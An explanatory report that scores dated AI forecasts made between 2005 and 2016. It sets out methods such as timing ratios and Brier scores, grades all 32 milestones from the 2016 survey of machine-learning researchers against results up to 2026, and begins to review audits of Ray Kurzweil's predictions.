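# How predictions about AI made from 2005 to 2016 turned out

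## What counts as a prediction that can be scored

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make machines do things that otherwise take human intelligence, and people have predicted its progress since the field began. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing estimated that by about 2000 a machine would pass for human some 30% of the time in a short typed conversation. Between 2005 and 2016 researchers, executives, economists and critics made many more dated predictions, about language, vision, games, programming, driving and robots. Many of those dates have passed as of December 2026, so the predictions can be compared with what happened. Such comparisons are rare for any technology. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) describes long-term accuracy checks as "almost non-existent".

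In 2005 AI was good at a few narrow things. A chess computer had beaten the world champion in 1997, and in October 2005 five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course with no ordinary traffic. Translation software was rough, and programs could barely name the objects in a photograph. In 2012 a neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers) won the ImageNet contest in labelling photographs, with an error rate of about 15% against 26% for the runner-up. Much of the field switched to the same method within a few years. By 2016 the program AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the board game Go. Other abilities were far behind. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. The survey included some context on the state of the art: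 a network that beat professional testers on 47% of old Atari video games after hundreds of hours of play, and a robot that could join single large LEGO pieces.

### Source, date, task and deadline

A prediction can be scored only if we know who made it, the date it was made, the task it was about, and either a deadline or that the prediction was "never". The sections that follow include only predictions from 2005 to 2016 that meet these requirements. A survey counts as a source if its organisers published the questions.

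"Computers will understand language" fails this test. It has no author and no date, and it is hard to say what would settle it. A program that translates a menu understands language in one sense, but in the philosopher John Searle's sense, even a program that conversed exactly as a person does would not. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) point out in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that Searle's 1980 "Chinese room" argument therefore puts no limit on what machines can do.

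A more precise version is among the 32 narrow tasks, or milestones, in the 2016 survey. Grace and colleagues asked when AI would answer any "easily Googleable" factoid question in ordinary language better than an expert with internet access. One example was the name of the poison in oleander plants. The pooled answers gave a 50% chance of this within 7.2 years, or by 2023. That prediction can be scored, and it includes the human standard that AI has to beat.

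The predictor has to make the claim precise, because anyone who does so afterwards, knowing the outcome, can make almost any claim come out true or false. Armstrong and colleagues recommend looking for the most reasonable testable version of a loose claim, and they warn against broadening an opponent's claim and narrowing one's own, as debaters do. They also advise going by the words as written at the time, because people misremember their own predictions as better than they were. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, adds that a vague forecast can still be scored if every reasonable reading leads to the same verdict. Many vague forecasts fail this test. For example, Muehlhauser asks whether a program that beats people at chess would count as one of the "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" that a 1964 forecast expected by 2000.

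Writers of political forecasts vigorously defended vague language, according to *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012). They argued that a phrase like "backing down" carries a meaning that a strict definition would lose. That seems fair, and a loosely worded warning may be worth heeding, but nobody can score it as a hit or a miss.

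A clearly worded forecast may still go unscored. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied a similar test to 769 forecasts about population, energy, technology and other subjects, and rejected only eight. It established what had happened for only 57% of the other 761, because time was short or reliable records were lacking.

### Why one claim can get two verdicts

A capability is something a machine has demonstrably done, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Deployment is regular use of the capability outside the laboratory. Mullins illustrates the difference with flying cars. A forecast that they would exist by 2010 came true because someone had built them, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then did not. Press reports of AI predictions often omit the verb that shows which of the two was predicted.

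The wording of a survey question can affect whether a prediction counts as correct. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked when each milestone would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. A later survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), used "achieved and made public" for an overlapping list of tasks. If a laboratory could have built a laundry-folding robot in 2021 but nobody did until 2025, a prediction of 2021 would be exactly right under the 2016 wording and four years too early under the later one. Feasibility is also hard to date. No one can observe what a laboratory could have done, so the usual evidence is a public demonstration, which shows only that the milestone was feasible by then. Scoring by demonstrations will therefore tend to make the 2016 predictions look a little more premature than they were.

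Scoring also has to distinguish doing something once from doing it reliably. A video of a robot folding one towel shows that folding a towel is possible. The laundry milestone requires folding as well and as fast as the median employee of a clothing shop, and another milestone requires machines to prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously". Where a predictor set a standard like these, that standard determines the verdict. Where the wording is ambiguous, the scorer should give separate, labelled verdicts on capability and deployment.

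Even a numerical target can shift, because testers revise their tests. The evaluation group METR measures the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, and it has revised this measure. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines seven systems that METR measured with both the old and new versions. Each doubling on the old scale matched about 1.2 doublings on the new one. Seven systems is a small sample, but a forecast that names a score without naming the version of the test could easily be right on one version and wrong on the other.

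### The verdict scale and the timing ratio

The resolution criteria of a prediction are the stated conditions under which it counts as true or false. Applying them gives one of five verdicts:

- Right: the event came when the predictor said it would, or stayed away for as long as the predictor said it would.
- Too soon: the predicted date came before the event. This includes events that are overdue and have still not happened.
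- Too late: the event came before the predicted date, or came at all after someone had said "never".
- Open: the event has not happened and the date has not arrived.
- Unscorable: the wording or the evidence does not allow a verdict.

Judging whether an event happened when the predictor said it would requires a margin. Mullins allows 30% of the forecast's span on either side, so a 1990 forecast for 2000 succeeds if the event happens between 1997 and 2003. The same margin suits estimates of a single year, including the years by which survey respondents thought an event had even odds of happening. But a promise to do something "by 2020" covers the whole period up to the deadline, so finishing early still counts as success.

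Older scales were less strict about lateness. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, describes a panel that in 2002 graded a hundred technology forecasts for the year 2000 as "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" or "What?". The panel used "Not Yet" for forecasts that had missed their deadline but might still come true. On the scale above, those forecasts would be graded as too soon.

A forecaster who gets a third of the dates right over a decade has done about as well as forecasters usually do. With the 30% margin, 152 of the 435 long-range forecasts that Mullins could check succeeded, or 35%. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies* cites an earlier study of technology forecasts that found success rates of 38–39% for horizons up to ten years and 14% for longer ones.

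The verdict gives the direction of an error. The timing ratio measures its size by dividing the number of years an event actually took by the number of years predicted. If someone said in 2010 that a task would take five years and it was achieved in 2020, the ratio is 10 ÷ 5 = 2. A ratio above 1 means the event took longer than forecast, and the 30% margin corresponds to ratios from 0.7 to 1.3. A three-year delay is a larger error on a three-year forecast than on a thirty-year one, which a plain difference in years would not show. A prediction of "never" has no ratio because it gives no number of years to divide by.

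If a predicted event has not happened, only a lower bound on its ratio is known. A 2015 promise for 2018 that is still unmet after eleven years has a ratio of at least 11 ÷ 3, or about 3.7. Leaving such cases out of an average is a mistake because it can make events seem to have happened sooner than forecast. For example, if five forecasts have ratios of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2, at least 2 and at least 3.7, the three finished ones average 0.83, but the median of all five is 1.2, however long the other two take. Some bounds provide almost no information, such as the current lower bound of about 0.3 for a 2016 forecast for 2050.

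The ratio also depends on what the predictor meant by naming a year. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, notes that some people name the year when an event becomes more likely than not, while others name the year when it seems almost certain. If a perfect forecaster always named the year by which an event had a 50% chance of happening, the ratio would still be above 1 half the time. This doesn't excuse a late launch when a company has announced a firm date.

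### Scoring probabilities

A few sources gave probabilities, and for these there is a better measure. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Here are three invented forecasts, made in 2010 about the end of 2020:

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program will have beaten the world's top Go player | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
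| Driverless taxis will serve most large cities | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| A program will have written a bestselling novel | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |

The sum is 0.54, and dividing by three gives a score of 0.18. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is zero, and answering 0.5 to every question scores 0.25. If the forecaster had been certain about the taxis, that prediction alone would have contributed 1.00 to the sum, and the score would have been 0.35, worse than answering 0.5 every time.

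The meteorologist Glenn Brier devised the score for rain forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that forecasters could not improve by saying something other than what they believed. The algebra is short. If a forecaster believes the probability is q and states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. (Brier added up the gaps for rain and for no rain, so the original scores run from 0 to 2, twice the modern ones.)

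A Brier score means little without a baseline. In Brier's example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. The forecaster scored 0.19 on the original scale, and saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42. For AI, *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports an average of 0.146, evidently on the modern scale, from a year-long forecasting tournament on the Metaculus website, when many of its questions were still unresolved. That is much better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. But if only a fifth of the resolved questions had come out "yes", answering 20% every time would have scored 0.16, only slightly worse than the crowd.

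Calibration is a related test. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events they gave a 70% chance happened. In a longer series of 85 rain forecasts, Brier found that it rained only half the time when the forecaster had put the chance at 80% or more. Good calibration is easy to fake by choosing easy questions. Muehlhauser notes that anyone can be perfectly calibrated about a fair coin, since they can give heads a 50% chance every time.

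Most public claims about AI use words such as "likely" instead of numbers, and readers interpret those words very differently. *How Much Better Can We Get When We Get Serious*, a 2016 set of slides by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, gives a range of 0.09 to 0.64 for "might happen" and 0.55 to 0.90 for "probable". Lehner and colleagues had several readers convert such words into numbers, averaged the results, and had other people who had not seen the forecasts judge what had happened. This works tolerably for a large set of documents, but it would give an illusion of precision for a single remark by an executive, so this report gives such remarks a verdict and, where possible, a timing ratio, but no Brier score.

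### Styles of reasoning

Two people can name the same year for different reasons, and only the reasons help with the next prediction. Five styles recur in the claims from 2005 to 2016. The examples are invented.

| Style | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference class | Predicts a new case from the record of similar past cases | "Home robots have always arrived years after the promised date, so this one will too." |
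| Trend extrapolation | Extends a measured curve, such as an error rate or playing strength, to a future date | "Go programs gain about a rank a year, so they will reach the champion in ten." |
| Hardware argument | Dates an ability from the year when enough computing power becomes affordable | "A computer as powerful as a brain will be cheap by 2025, so machines will think by then." |
| Appeal to complexity | Holds that the mind or the world is too intricate to capture soon | "City driving takes common sense, so it is decades away." |
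| Task analysis | Asks what kinds of step a job requires | "Bookkeeping follows rules and nursing does not, so bookkeeping will go first." |

Trend extrapolation and the hardware argument both rely on a curve. Trend extrapolation uses playing strength, which is the ability being predicted, while the hardware argument uses computing power, which is only one of the things needed to produce it. Armstrong and colleagues observe that someone still has to judge how much computing power is enough. Choosing a reference class involves a similar but unstated judgement about which cases are alike.

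Some evidence from outside AI suggests that the forecasting method matters. In Mullins's data, 48% of forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded, against 16% of those based on asking experts. However, nearly all of the expert forecasts came from one 1964 study, so the difference may reflect that study more than experts in general.

### Which predictions survive to be scored

Muehlhauser complains that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on anecdotes, with believers listing predictions that look brilliant and doubters listing bad mistakes. With AI predictions too, people remember spectacular errors and forget cautious estimates that were off by two years, so a collection of famous quotations will make forecasters in general look worse than they were.

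Published predictions with dates also tend toward earlier dates. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and each expect human-level AI in a different decade. Those who expect it before 2050 mention it. The others have no reason to, so nobody records their views. Databases sometimes omit skeptical views that were made public. The software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass Turing's test by 2029, and an early database of AI predictions listed the bet as a forecast by Kurzweil and left out Kapor's side. Critics also seldom give dates, which protects them from this kind of audit but denies them credit when they are right.

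Experts may also be too optimistic because of who enters the field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect rapid progress are more likely to become AI researchers, and finds that researchers working on human-level AI gave dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers. The reasoning is sensible, but it predates the recent advances, and researchers have since moved their forecasts earlier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that, of the 32 milestones from the 2016 survey that later surveys repeated, 21 had earlier expected dates in 2023 than in 2022. This doesn't prove that the earlier forecasts were wrong, but researchers who kept finding their forecasts too optimistic would be unlikely to revise them in this direction.

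These distortions affect surveys least, because the organisers choose the questions and most respondents answer whatever they are asked. When grading individual predictors, the best protection is to choose whom to include before looking at their results. Luu, a programmer who graded well-known futurists, took the names from Wikipedia's list. None of them had a good record. Luu then added better forecasters from memory, conceding that this reintroduced bias.

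Predictions that something will "never" happen are hard to score because events can refute them but cannot confirm them. A *New York Times* editorial of 1920 held that spaceflight was impossible because a rocket has nothing to push against in a vacuum. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), itself a sceptical paper, cites the editorial as a caution. If rockets had never flown, the editorial's claim would still be unresolved. So if ten critics say "never" and machines prove three of them wrong, the critics have three misses, seven open cases and no hits. Dropping the open cases would give them a success rate of zero, which is absurd. The fair figure is three refuted out of ten so far, and the number refuted can only rise.

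## The 2016 survey of researchers, scored after ten years

The 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues avoids most of these distortions, and the period covered by its ten-year forecasts ended in mid-2026.

### The respondents and the questions

The organisers contacted 1,634 researchers with papers at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, 352 (21%) responded, most of whom worked in universities. Those who did not respond had more citations on average (4,528 against 2,741) and had spent longer in the field (11.1 years against 8.6), so respondents were slightly more junior. That may not matter much, since neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected human-level AI.

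Each respondent judged four of the 32 milestones, chosen at random. This kept the questionnaire to about 12 minutes, but meant that only 24 to 52 people judged each milestone.

The organisers also split the respondents between two versions of the question, and AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the median answers to both. The fixed-years group gave the chance that a task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The fixed-probabilities group gave the number of years until that chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Both groups were estimating points on the same curve, so their answers should have agreed, but they differed on when AI could compose a song good enough for the US Top 40. The fixed-probabilities group's median answer implied a 50% chance within ten years, while the fixed-years group's was 27.5%.

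A task counted as "feasible" if a top laboratory could do it in less than a year. A demonstration in the spring of 2027 could therefore still show that a task was feasible when the ten years ended, so any verdict of "no" in December 2026 is provisional.

### Thirteen milestones or twenty-eight

The fixed-years group's median probabilities for ten years ahead add up to 12.91, which implies that about 13 of the 32 milestones would be reached by mid-2026. The fixed-probabilities group's medians give 28 of the 32 at least even odds by the same date. Both figures are correct, and much of the gap arises because the first is a sum of probabilities and the second is a count of milestones with at least even odds.

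Researchers who gave 28 tasks even odds were predicting far fewer than 28 successes. Fifteen of the 28 had a median of exactly ten years, probably because ten is a round number. At even odds, seven or eight of those fifteen would be expected to succeed within ten years. Linear interpolation between each task's 10%, 50% and 90% dates gives an expected total of about 18 successes for the fixed-probabilities group.

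The remaining gap, 13 against 18, is a real effect of the wording. More than half of it comes from nine tasks, including phone banking, laundry and poker. The fixed-probabilities group, asked when AI would have a 90% chance of managing each of these, gave answers within ten years, while the fixed-years group, asked how likely each was by 2026, gave an average of 57%.

Grace and colleagues found effects of this kind in all their timing questions. They knew of no good evidence about which version is more accurate, so they averaged the two. On the averaged curves, 20 of the 32 milestones reached a 50% probability within ten years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also reports the gap in the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The fixed-years answers are easier to score at ten years because they give a probability for that date without interpolation.

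### An early score in 2023

Levermore (2023) scored the survey in February 2023, six and a half years after it closed, using the fixed-probabilities answers. Because of the "less than a year" clause, Levermore counted only what respondents had expected in the first five and a half years. They had expected about 9 milestones to be met, and Levermore judged that 10 had been. Levermore said many of the verdicts were matters of judgement and gave a range of 7 to 15 for the number met.

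The Brier score was 0.21. Levermore then tested whether the forecasts were too early or too late overall. Stretching every forecast by a factor of 1.5 worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27 (the post gives both figures), and shortening every forecast by the same factor worsened it to 0.29. Shuffling the dates among the milestones gave 0.31, which suggests that the respondents knew something about which tasks would come first. AI had progressed faster than forecast in text generation and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

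This was a decent result, but less impressive than it looks. Someone who gave every milestone a 31% chance, the share Levermore counted as reached, would also have scored 0.21. That forecast would have required knowing in advance how many milestones would be reached, but nothing about any particular task. Levermore's method was also rough. If respondents gave a task a 10% chance of being achieved within three years and a 50% chance within ten, Levermore used 10% for year five and a half, which made them look more cautious than they were.

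### Mathematics, decades early

The Putnam competition is an annual contest for North American undergraduates. It has twelve problems worth ten points each, and the median score is often close to zero. The fixed-years group gave AI a 5% chance of matching the best human entrants within ten years. It gave the same chance to a system that would "routinely and autonomously" think up and prove theorems fit for top journals. Averaging the two versions of the question, Grace and colleagues got a 50% chance by around 2050 for the Putnam and by around 2060 for the theorems.

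In July 2024 AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, reached silver-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best human score that year was 90. In 2026 AI systems proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and computers checked some of the proofs line by line.

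The theorem milestone counts as feasible even though people chose those conjectures and the milestone requires the machine to generate its own theorems. A laboratory whose systems can settle famous problems could surely have them propose and prove lesser ones within a year, which is all the definition of "feasible" requires. Both milestones were reached in much less time than forecast, with timing ratios of about 0.3 for the Putnam and about 0.25 for the theorems.

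Researchers were still making this mistake in October 2023, when, according to *Thousands of AI Authors*, they expected AI to write a bestselling novel some 20 years before it produced publishable theorems. They may have ranked tasks by how hard people find them. Mathematics is hard for people, but a computer can check a formal proof, so a program can attempt enormous numbers of problems and learn from the attempts that work.

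### Angry Birds, the safest bet

In the phone game Angry Birds, the player fires birds from a catapult to knock down towers of blocks. Researchers hold a contest for programs that play it, and the milestone was for a program to beat the best human players on new levels. The fixed-years group gave this a 90% chance of happening within ten years, higher than for any other milestone. The fixed-probabilities group gave it a 50% chance within four years.

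Levermore judged the Angry Birds forecast unmet in February 2023, and the game's AI contest has still produced no well-known defeat of the best human players. The contest's organisers had cited the survey's forecast as a reason to do better. The game is hard for a program, which must guess from a picture how a tower will fall and gets only a few shots at it. Few people with money care about the game, and the entrants have mostly been small university teams.

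The Angry Birds forecast is hard to score. Respondents were told to ignore whether anyone would bother to build a superhuman player, and a company that can build a system to prove old conjectures could probably build one in a year. The 90% estimate may therefore have been sound under the survey's wording. But it was too early judged by public demonstrations, with a timing ratio of at least 3.5 against the combined even-odds estimate of three years. Public demonstrations are the better standard for scoring, because otherwise almost any neglected task would count as done.

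### Laundry against a shop employee

The fixed-years group gave the laundry milestone 55% at ten years, and the combined estimate put even odds at 5.6 years, early in 2022.

In October 2022, MPR News reported that a two-armed robot system called SpeedFolding had set a robot record for folding clothes. The system, from researchers in California and Germany, folded 30 to 40 crumpled garments an hour and succeeded 93% of the time. Earlier systems had managed three to six an hour.

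The best comparison with human speed comes from Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, who reviewed the evidence in February 2026. Speed depended heavily on the item:

| Item and robot developer | Speed against a person |
|---|---|
| Napkins, Dyna Robotics | About 60% of human speed |
| Towels, Physical Intelligence and Figure | About five times slower |
| Jeans, Physical Intelligence | At least ten times slower |
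| Inside-out T-shirt, Physical Intelligence | About twenty times slower |

Success rates also fell as the items got harder. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. Even the napkin figure of 60% of human speed is somewhat suspect. Dyna's robot folded just over 850 napkins in 24 hours, or about one every 100 seconds, so the person in the comparison would have taken a full minute over each napkin.

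Reporters and customers saw the same slowness. At a trade show in January 2026, a Heise reporter watched the Dyna machine take up to five tries to catch a corner of cloth (*Dyna-robot folds laundry by itself*, 2026). In a San Francisco laundromat, robots running Physical Intelligence's software folded mixed loads for paying customers, but the company reported that remote staff still had to step in (Physical Intelligence, 2026).

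Progress was quick during the rest of the year. In September, *Optimizing a Chinese Robot with AI Cuts Clothing-Folding Time by 25 Seconds* (Financial News, 2026) reported that XYZ had cut its folding time from 50 seconds to 25, with 96% success. At that rate a robot would fold 144 garments an hour, about four times SpeedFolding's pace. By December, the French start-up Gobano had run a towel-folding robot for an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) gives its success rate as 99.5% and its output as 68% of a human worker's.

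Reliability has also improved outside laundries. In the autumn, the American company Sunday put its robot Memo into 20 unfamiliar homes. 周 (2026) reports in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* that Memo folded 1,860 garments there and worked without remote control 99.8% of the time. In July, the company had reported 99.1% success at folding in unfamiliar places.

These robots come close to parts of the milestone. Gobano's robot is nearly fast enough with identical white towels. Memo handles varied clothes reliably, but that doesn't show it can keep up with a shop employee. The milestone requires both speed and quality on the sort of clothes a shop sells, and no robot has shown both. The even-odds forecast was too early, with a timing ratio of at least 1.9. Of the "no" verdicts, this one is the most likely to change by mid-2027.

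### The five-kilometre race

The third robot case had the opposite result. The fixed-years group gave only a 30% chance that a two-legged robot would beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets within ten years. The fixed-probabilities group expected the chance to reach 50% at ten years.

On 19 April 2026 a humanoid robot called Lightning, made by the Chinese phone company Honor, won a half-marathon for robots in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds. The Associated Press's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026) reports that it steered itself. Another Honor robot finished in 48:19, but it was remote-controlled, and the rules favoured robots that navigated on their own.

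The milestone concerns 5 km, so the half-marathon times need converting. Lightning covered 21.0975 km in 3,026 seconds, an average of 143.4 seconds per kilometre, or 11:57 per 5 km.

| Runner | Time or average pace for 5 km |
|---|---|
| Honor's remote-controlled robot, half-marathon pace | 11:27 |
| Lightning, half-marathon pace | 11:57 |
| Joshua Cheptegei, 5,000 m track record set in 2020 | 12:35 |
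| Berihu Aregawi, 5 km road record set in 2021 | 12:49 |
| Jacob Kiplimo, half-marathon record pace, March 2026 | 13:35 |
| Winning robot in the 2025 Beijing race | 38:05 |

So Lightning averaged 52 seconds per 5 km faster than Aregawi's road record, and kept that up for more than four times the distance.

It seems fair to count the milestone as reached, despite some objections. The robots ran in a separate lane from the human entrants, the fastest of whom took 1:07:47, so no elite runner lost to a robot head to head. Lightning also hit a barricade and fell near the end, and people helped it up, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026). A strict referee would disqualify a human runner for getting less help than that. But the fall came on the last stretch of a race four times as long as the milestone requires, and the finishing time includes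 it. The milestone's wording also doesn't require the robot to steer itself.

The combined even-odds estimate was 11.8 years, and the race came after 9.9, a ratio of about 0.8. That forecast was right. Under the survey's definition of "feasible", though, if Honor could build Lightning by April 2026, the task had arguably been feasible since about April 2025. Hardly anyone watching that month's race in Beijing would have said so, since the best robot needed 2 hours 40 minutes and only 6 of 21 entrants finished.

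The roboticist Alan Fern, quoted in Smithsonian magazine, thinks the result reflects Chinese skill in making robot hardware more than a scientific advance. That could help explain why robots reached the running milestone before the folding one. Running fast depends heavily on motors, cooling and leg design, and the road stays still, while a shirt changes shape each time a robot touches it.

### All 32 milestones

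The table lists the milestones from most to least expected by the fixed-years group. "Yes" means public results meet the milestone as worded, or come so close that a top laboratory could clearly close the gap within a year. "Leaning yes" and "leaning no" mark verdicts that reasonable people could dispute. "No" means public results fall clearly short.

For the row on assembling LEGO, the nearest evidence is Rivière and Denain's finding that robotic assembly of flat-pack furniture is still at an early research stage. For the row on learning an unfamiliar game quickly, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI struggled to learn from experience on a complex board game.

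| Task in brief | Chance at ten years | Feasible by mid-2026? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players on new Angry Birds levels | 90% | Leaning no | No well-known win; little serious effort |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players from video of the screen | 70% | Leaning no | AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, but read data from the game directly |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 70% | Yes | Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player tables in 2019 |
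| Transcribe accented speech in noise like a typical person | 65% | Yes | Levermore counted it as reached in 2023 |
| Produce a song that passes for a particular artist's | 60% | Leaning yes | AI songs fool most listeners; the wording asks for experienced ones |
| Assemble any LEGO set with general-purpose robot hardware | 57.5% | No | Robots manage only fragments of comparable assembly |
| Fold laundry like the median shop employee | 55% | No | 68% of a worker's output, on towels only |
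| Translate like a fluent amateur in most popular languages | 50% | Yes | Ordinary use of language models |
| Group images of unseen kinds of object | 50% | Yes | Levermore counted it as reached in 2023 |
| Turn a video of a scene into a realistic video from a new angle | 50% | Yes | Software has rebuilt 3D scenes from footage since about 2020 |
| Read text aloud so that an expert can't tell it from an actor | 50% | Leaning yes | Cloned voices fool ordinary listeners; experts are a harder test |
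| Beat professional testers on all Atari games | 50% | Leaning yes | Agent57 passed the human baseline on all 57 standard games in 2020; hundreds more exist |
| Learn to sort lists much longer than any in training | 50% | Yes | Levermore counted it as reached in 2023 |
| Write readable Python for simple algorithms | 50% | Yes | Routine for language models |
| Answer factoid questions better than an expert with the web | 50% | Yes | Chatbots with web search |
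| Answer open-ended factual questions better than such an expert | 50% | Yes | Chatbots with web search |
| Do phone banking as well as human operators | 40% | Leaning yes | Voice agents handle varied requests; they may annoy callers more |
| Beat novices on half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 40% | Leaning no | EfficientZero matched human testers on typical games in 2021, after two hours' play |
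| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 40% | Yes | Routine for language models |
| Translate speech in a new language, learning from subtitled films | 30% | Leaning yes | Whisper learned speech translation from captioned web audio in 2022 |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 30% | Yes | 11:57 pace over a half-marathon |
| Explain a machine's game moves so that a layman is satisfied | 30% | Leaning yes | Language models give fluent explanations, perhaps not the true reasons |
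| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 27.5% | Leaning yes | AI-made songs entered Billboard's genre charts in 2025 |
| Recognise an object anywhere after one labelled picture | 25% | Leaning yes | Image models match objects to one example; human parity is unproven |
| Play a random computer game like a novice within ten minutes | 25% | Leaning no | Epoch AI found weak learning from experience |
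| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 25% | Yes | Routine for language models |
| Translate a newly discovered language from one parallel text | 20% | Leaning no | Gemini 1.5 learned to translate Kalamang in 2024, but from a whole grammar book |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 20% | Leaning yes | Programs recover known equations from data; doing their own experiments is harder |
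| Beat the best Go players after only as many games as they have played | 10% | No | The strongest programs train on millions of games |
| Prove publishable theorems routinely and autonomously | 5% | Yes | Proofs of decades-old conjectures in 2026 |
| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition | 5% | Yes | 118 out of 120, against a human best of 90 |
| Write a *New York Times* best-seller | 1% | Leaning no | The list measures sales, which also depend on an author's fame |

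Of the 32 milestones, 14 were clear successes, 9 probable successes, 6 probable failures and 3 clear failures. The best estimate is that 23 were reached, with a range from 14 (only the clear successes) to 29 (everything except the clear failures). Even 14 is more than the 13 that the fixed-years medians implied, so the respondents as a group expected too few milestones to be reached.

Their probabilities also scored badly. On the best estimate, the fixed-years answers get a Brier score of 0.35, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. The score is 0.27 if only the clear successes count and 0.38 if all 15 disputed tasks count too. The most favorable combination of verdicts on the disputed tasks lowers it to 0.23. The fixed-probabilities answers do a little better, at about 0.30 on the best estimate, because they were more optimistic.

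Grouping the milestones by the chance the respondents gave them shows where the error lies:

| Chance at ten years | Milestones | Average chance | Reached, best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 7 | 67% | 3 |
| 27.5% to 50% | 16 | 43% | 15 |
| 25% or less | 9 | 15% | 5 |

The ten-year forecasts averaged 40% for the tasks that AI achieved and 41% for those it didn't, so they gave almost no information about which tasks AI would achieve. This result is surprising after Levermore's shuffling test. Much of it is due to the four misses in the top group, which were two games (Angry Birds and StarCraft) and two tasks for robot hands (laundry and LEGO). The respondents were overconfident about these four and underconfident about nearly all the tasks involving words, sound, pictures and proofs. Levermore saw the same pattern in 2023, but it was much weaker then.

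The forecasts scored worse in 2026 than in 2023 because in those three years AI achieved many of the tasks they had rated unlikely. Most of the forecasts gave probabilities below 50%, which scored well in 2023, when most of the tasks were still undone. The two mathematics milestones alone account for about a sixth of the total error.

### What the medians hide

A median is only the middle answer. For the novel, the fixed-years median of 1% means that about half the group gave 1% or less, and it would be the same whether the rest gave 2% or 40%. The sum of the medians, 12.9, also need not match the number that the average respondent expected. The groups were also small. Only 24 people judged StarCraft, roughly a dozen for each version of the question, so one or two different respondents could have changed the result.

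The disagreements the organisers reported were wide. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected human-level AI in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Some individuals may have forecast the milestones very well, but each forecast only four, which is too few to reliably tell skill from luck.

Competent scorers also disagree about the verdicts. Levermore counted the Atari milestone as unmet three years after Agent57, presumably because the milestone specifies "all" games. Levermore also counted the history essay as unmet in February 2023, when students had been using ChatGPT for three months. StarCraft is hard to score for a different reason. DeepMind largely moved on after AlphaStar's success in 2019, so the lack of a stronger program since then reflects the company's priorities more than its ability to build one.

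*Thousands of AI Authors* compares the 2016 forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2022 and 2023, and the expected dates for 15 of them had moved later. Part of that shift was unavoidable, because the organisers kept every task, including any that AI had already done, and asked how many years remained. A task that respondents had once expected in 2019 could only move later. The forecast for the Putnam competition moved earlier. Its even-odds date was around 2050 in the 2016 survey, but by 2023 researchers expected it within ten years, and a machine outscored every human entrant in 2025.

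## Panels that graded Kurzweil and other futurists

An audit of one author's predictions can give better evidence of whether that person forecasts well than the 2016 survey, which could not show this for any individual. The organisers take everything the author predicted for a given year, split it into separate statements, and ask several people to grade each one. Including every prediction prevents cherry-picking, and using several graders shows how much the verdict depends on the grader.

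Audits of futurists usually grade the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has published hundreds of predictions with dates attached. Most use his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which describes life in 2009, 2019 and later years. The book is too early to be evidence about predictions made from 2005 to 2016. Audits of it are still useful as examples of the method, and the book relies on the same argument about hardware that Kurzweil made again in 2005.

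### One book, very different scores

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, graded his own 147 predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. Counting the first two groups as correct, he claimed a success rate of 86% (127 out of 147).

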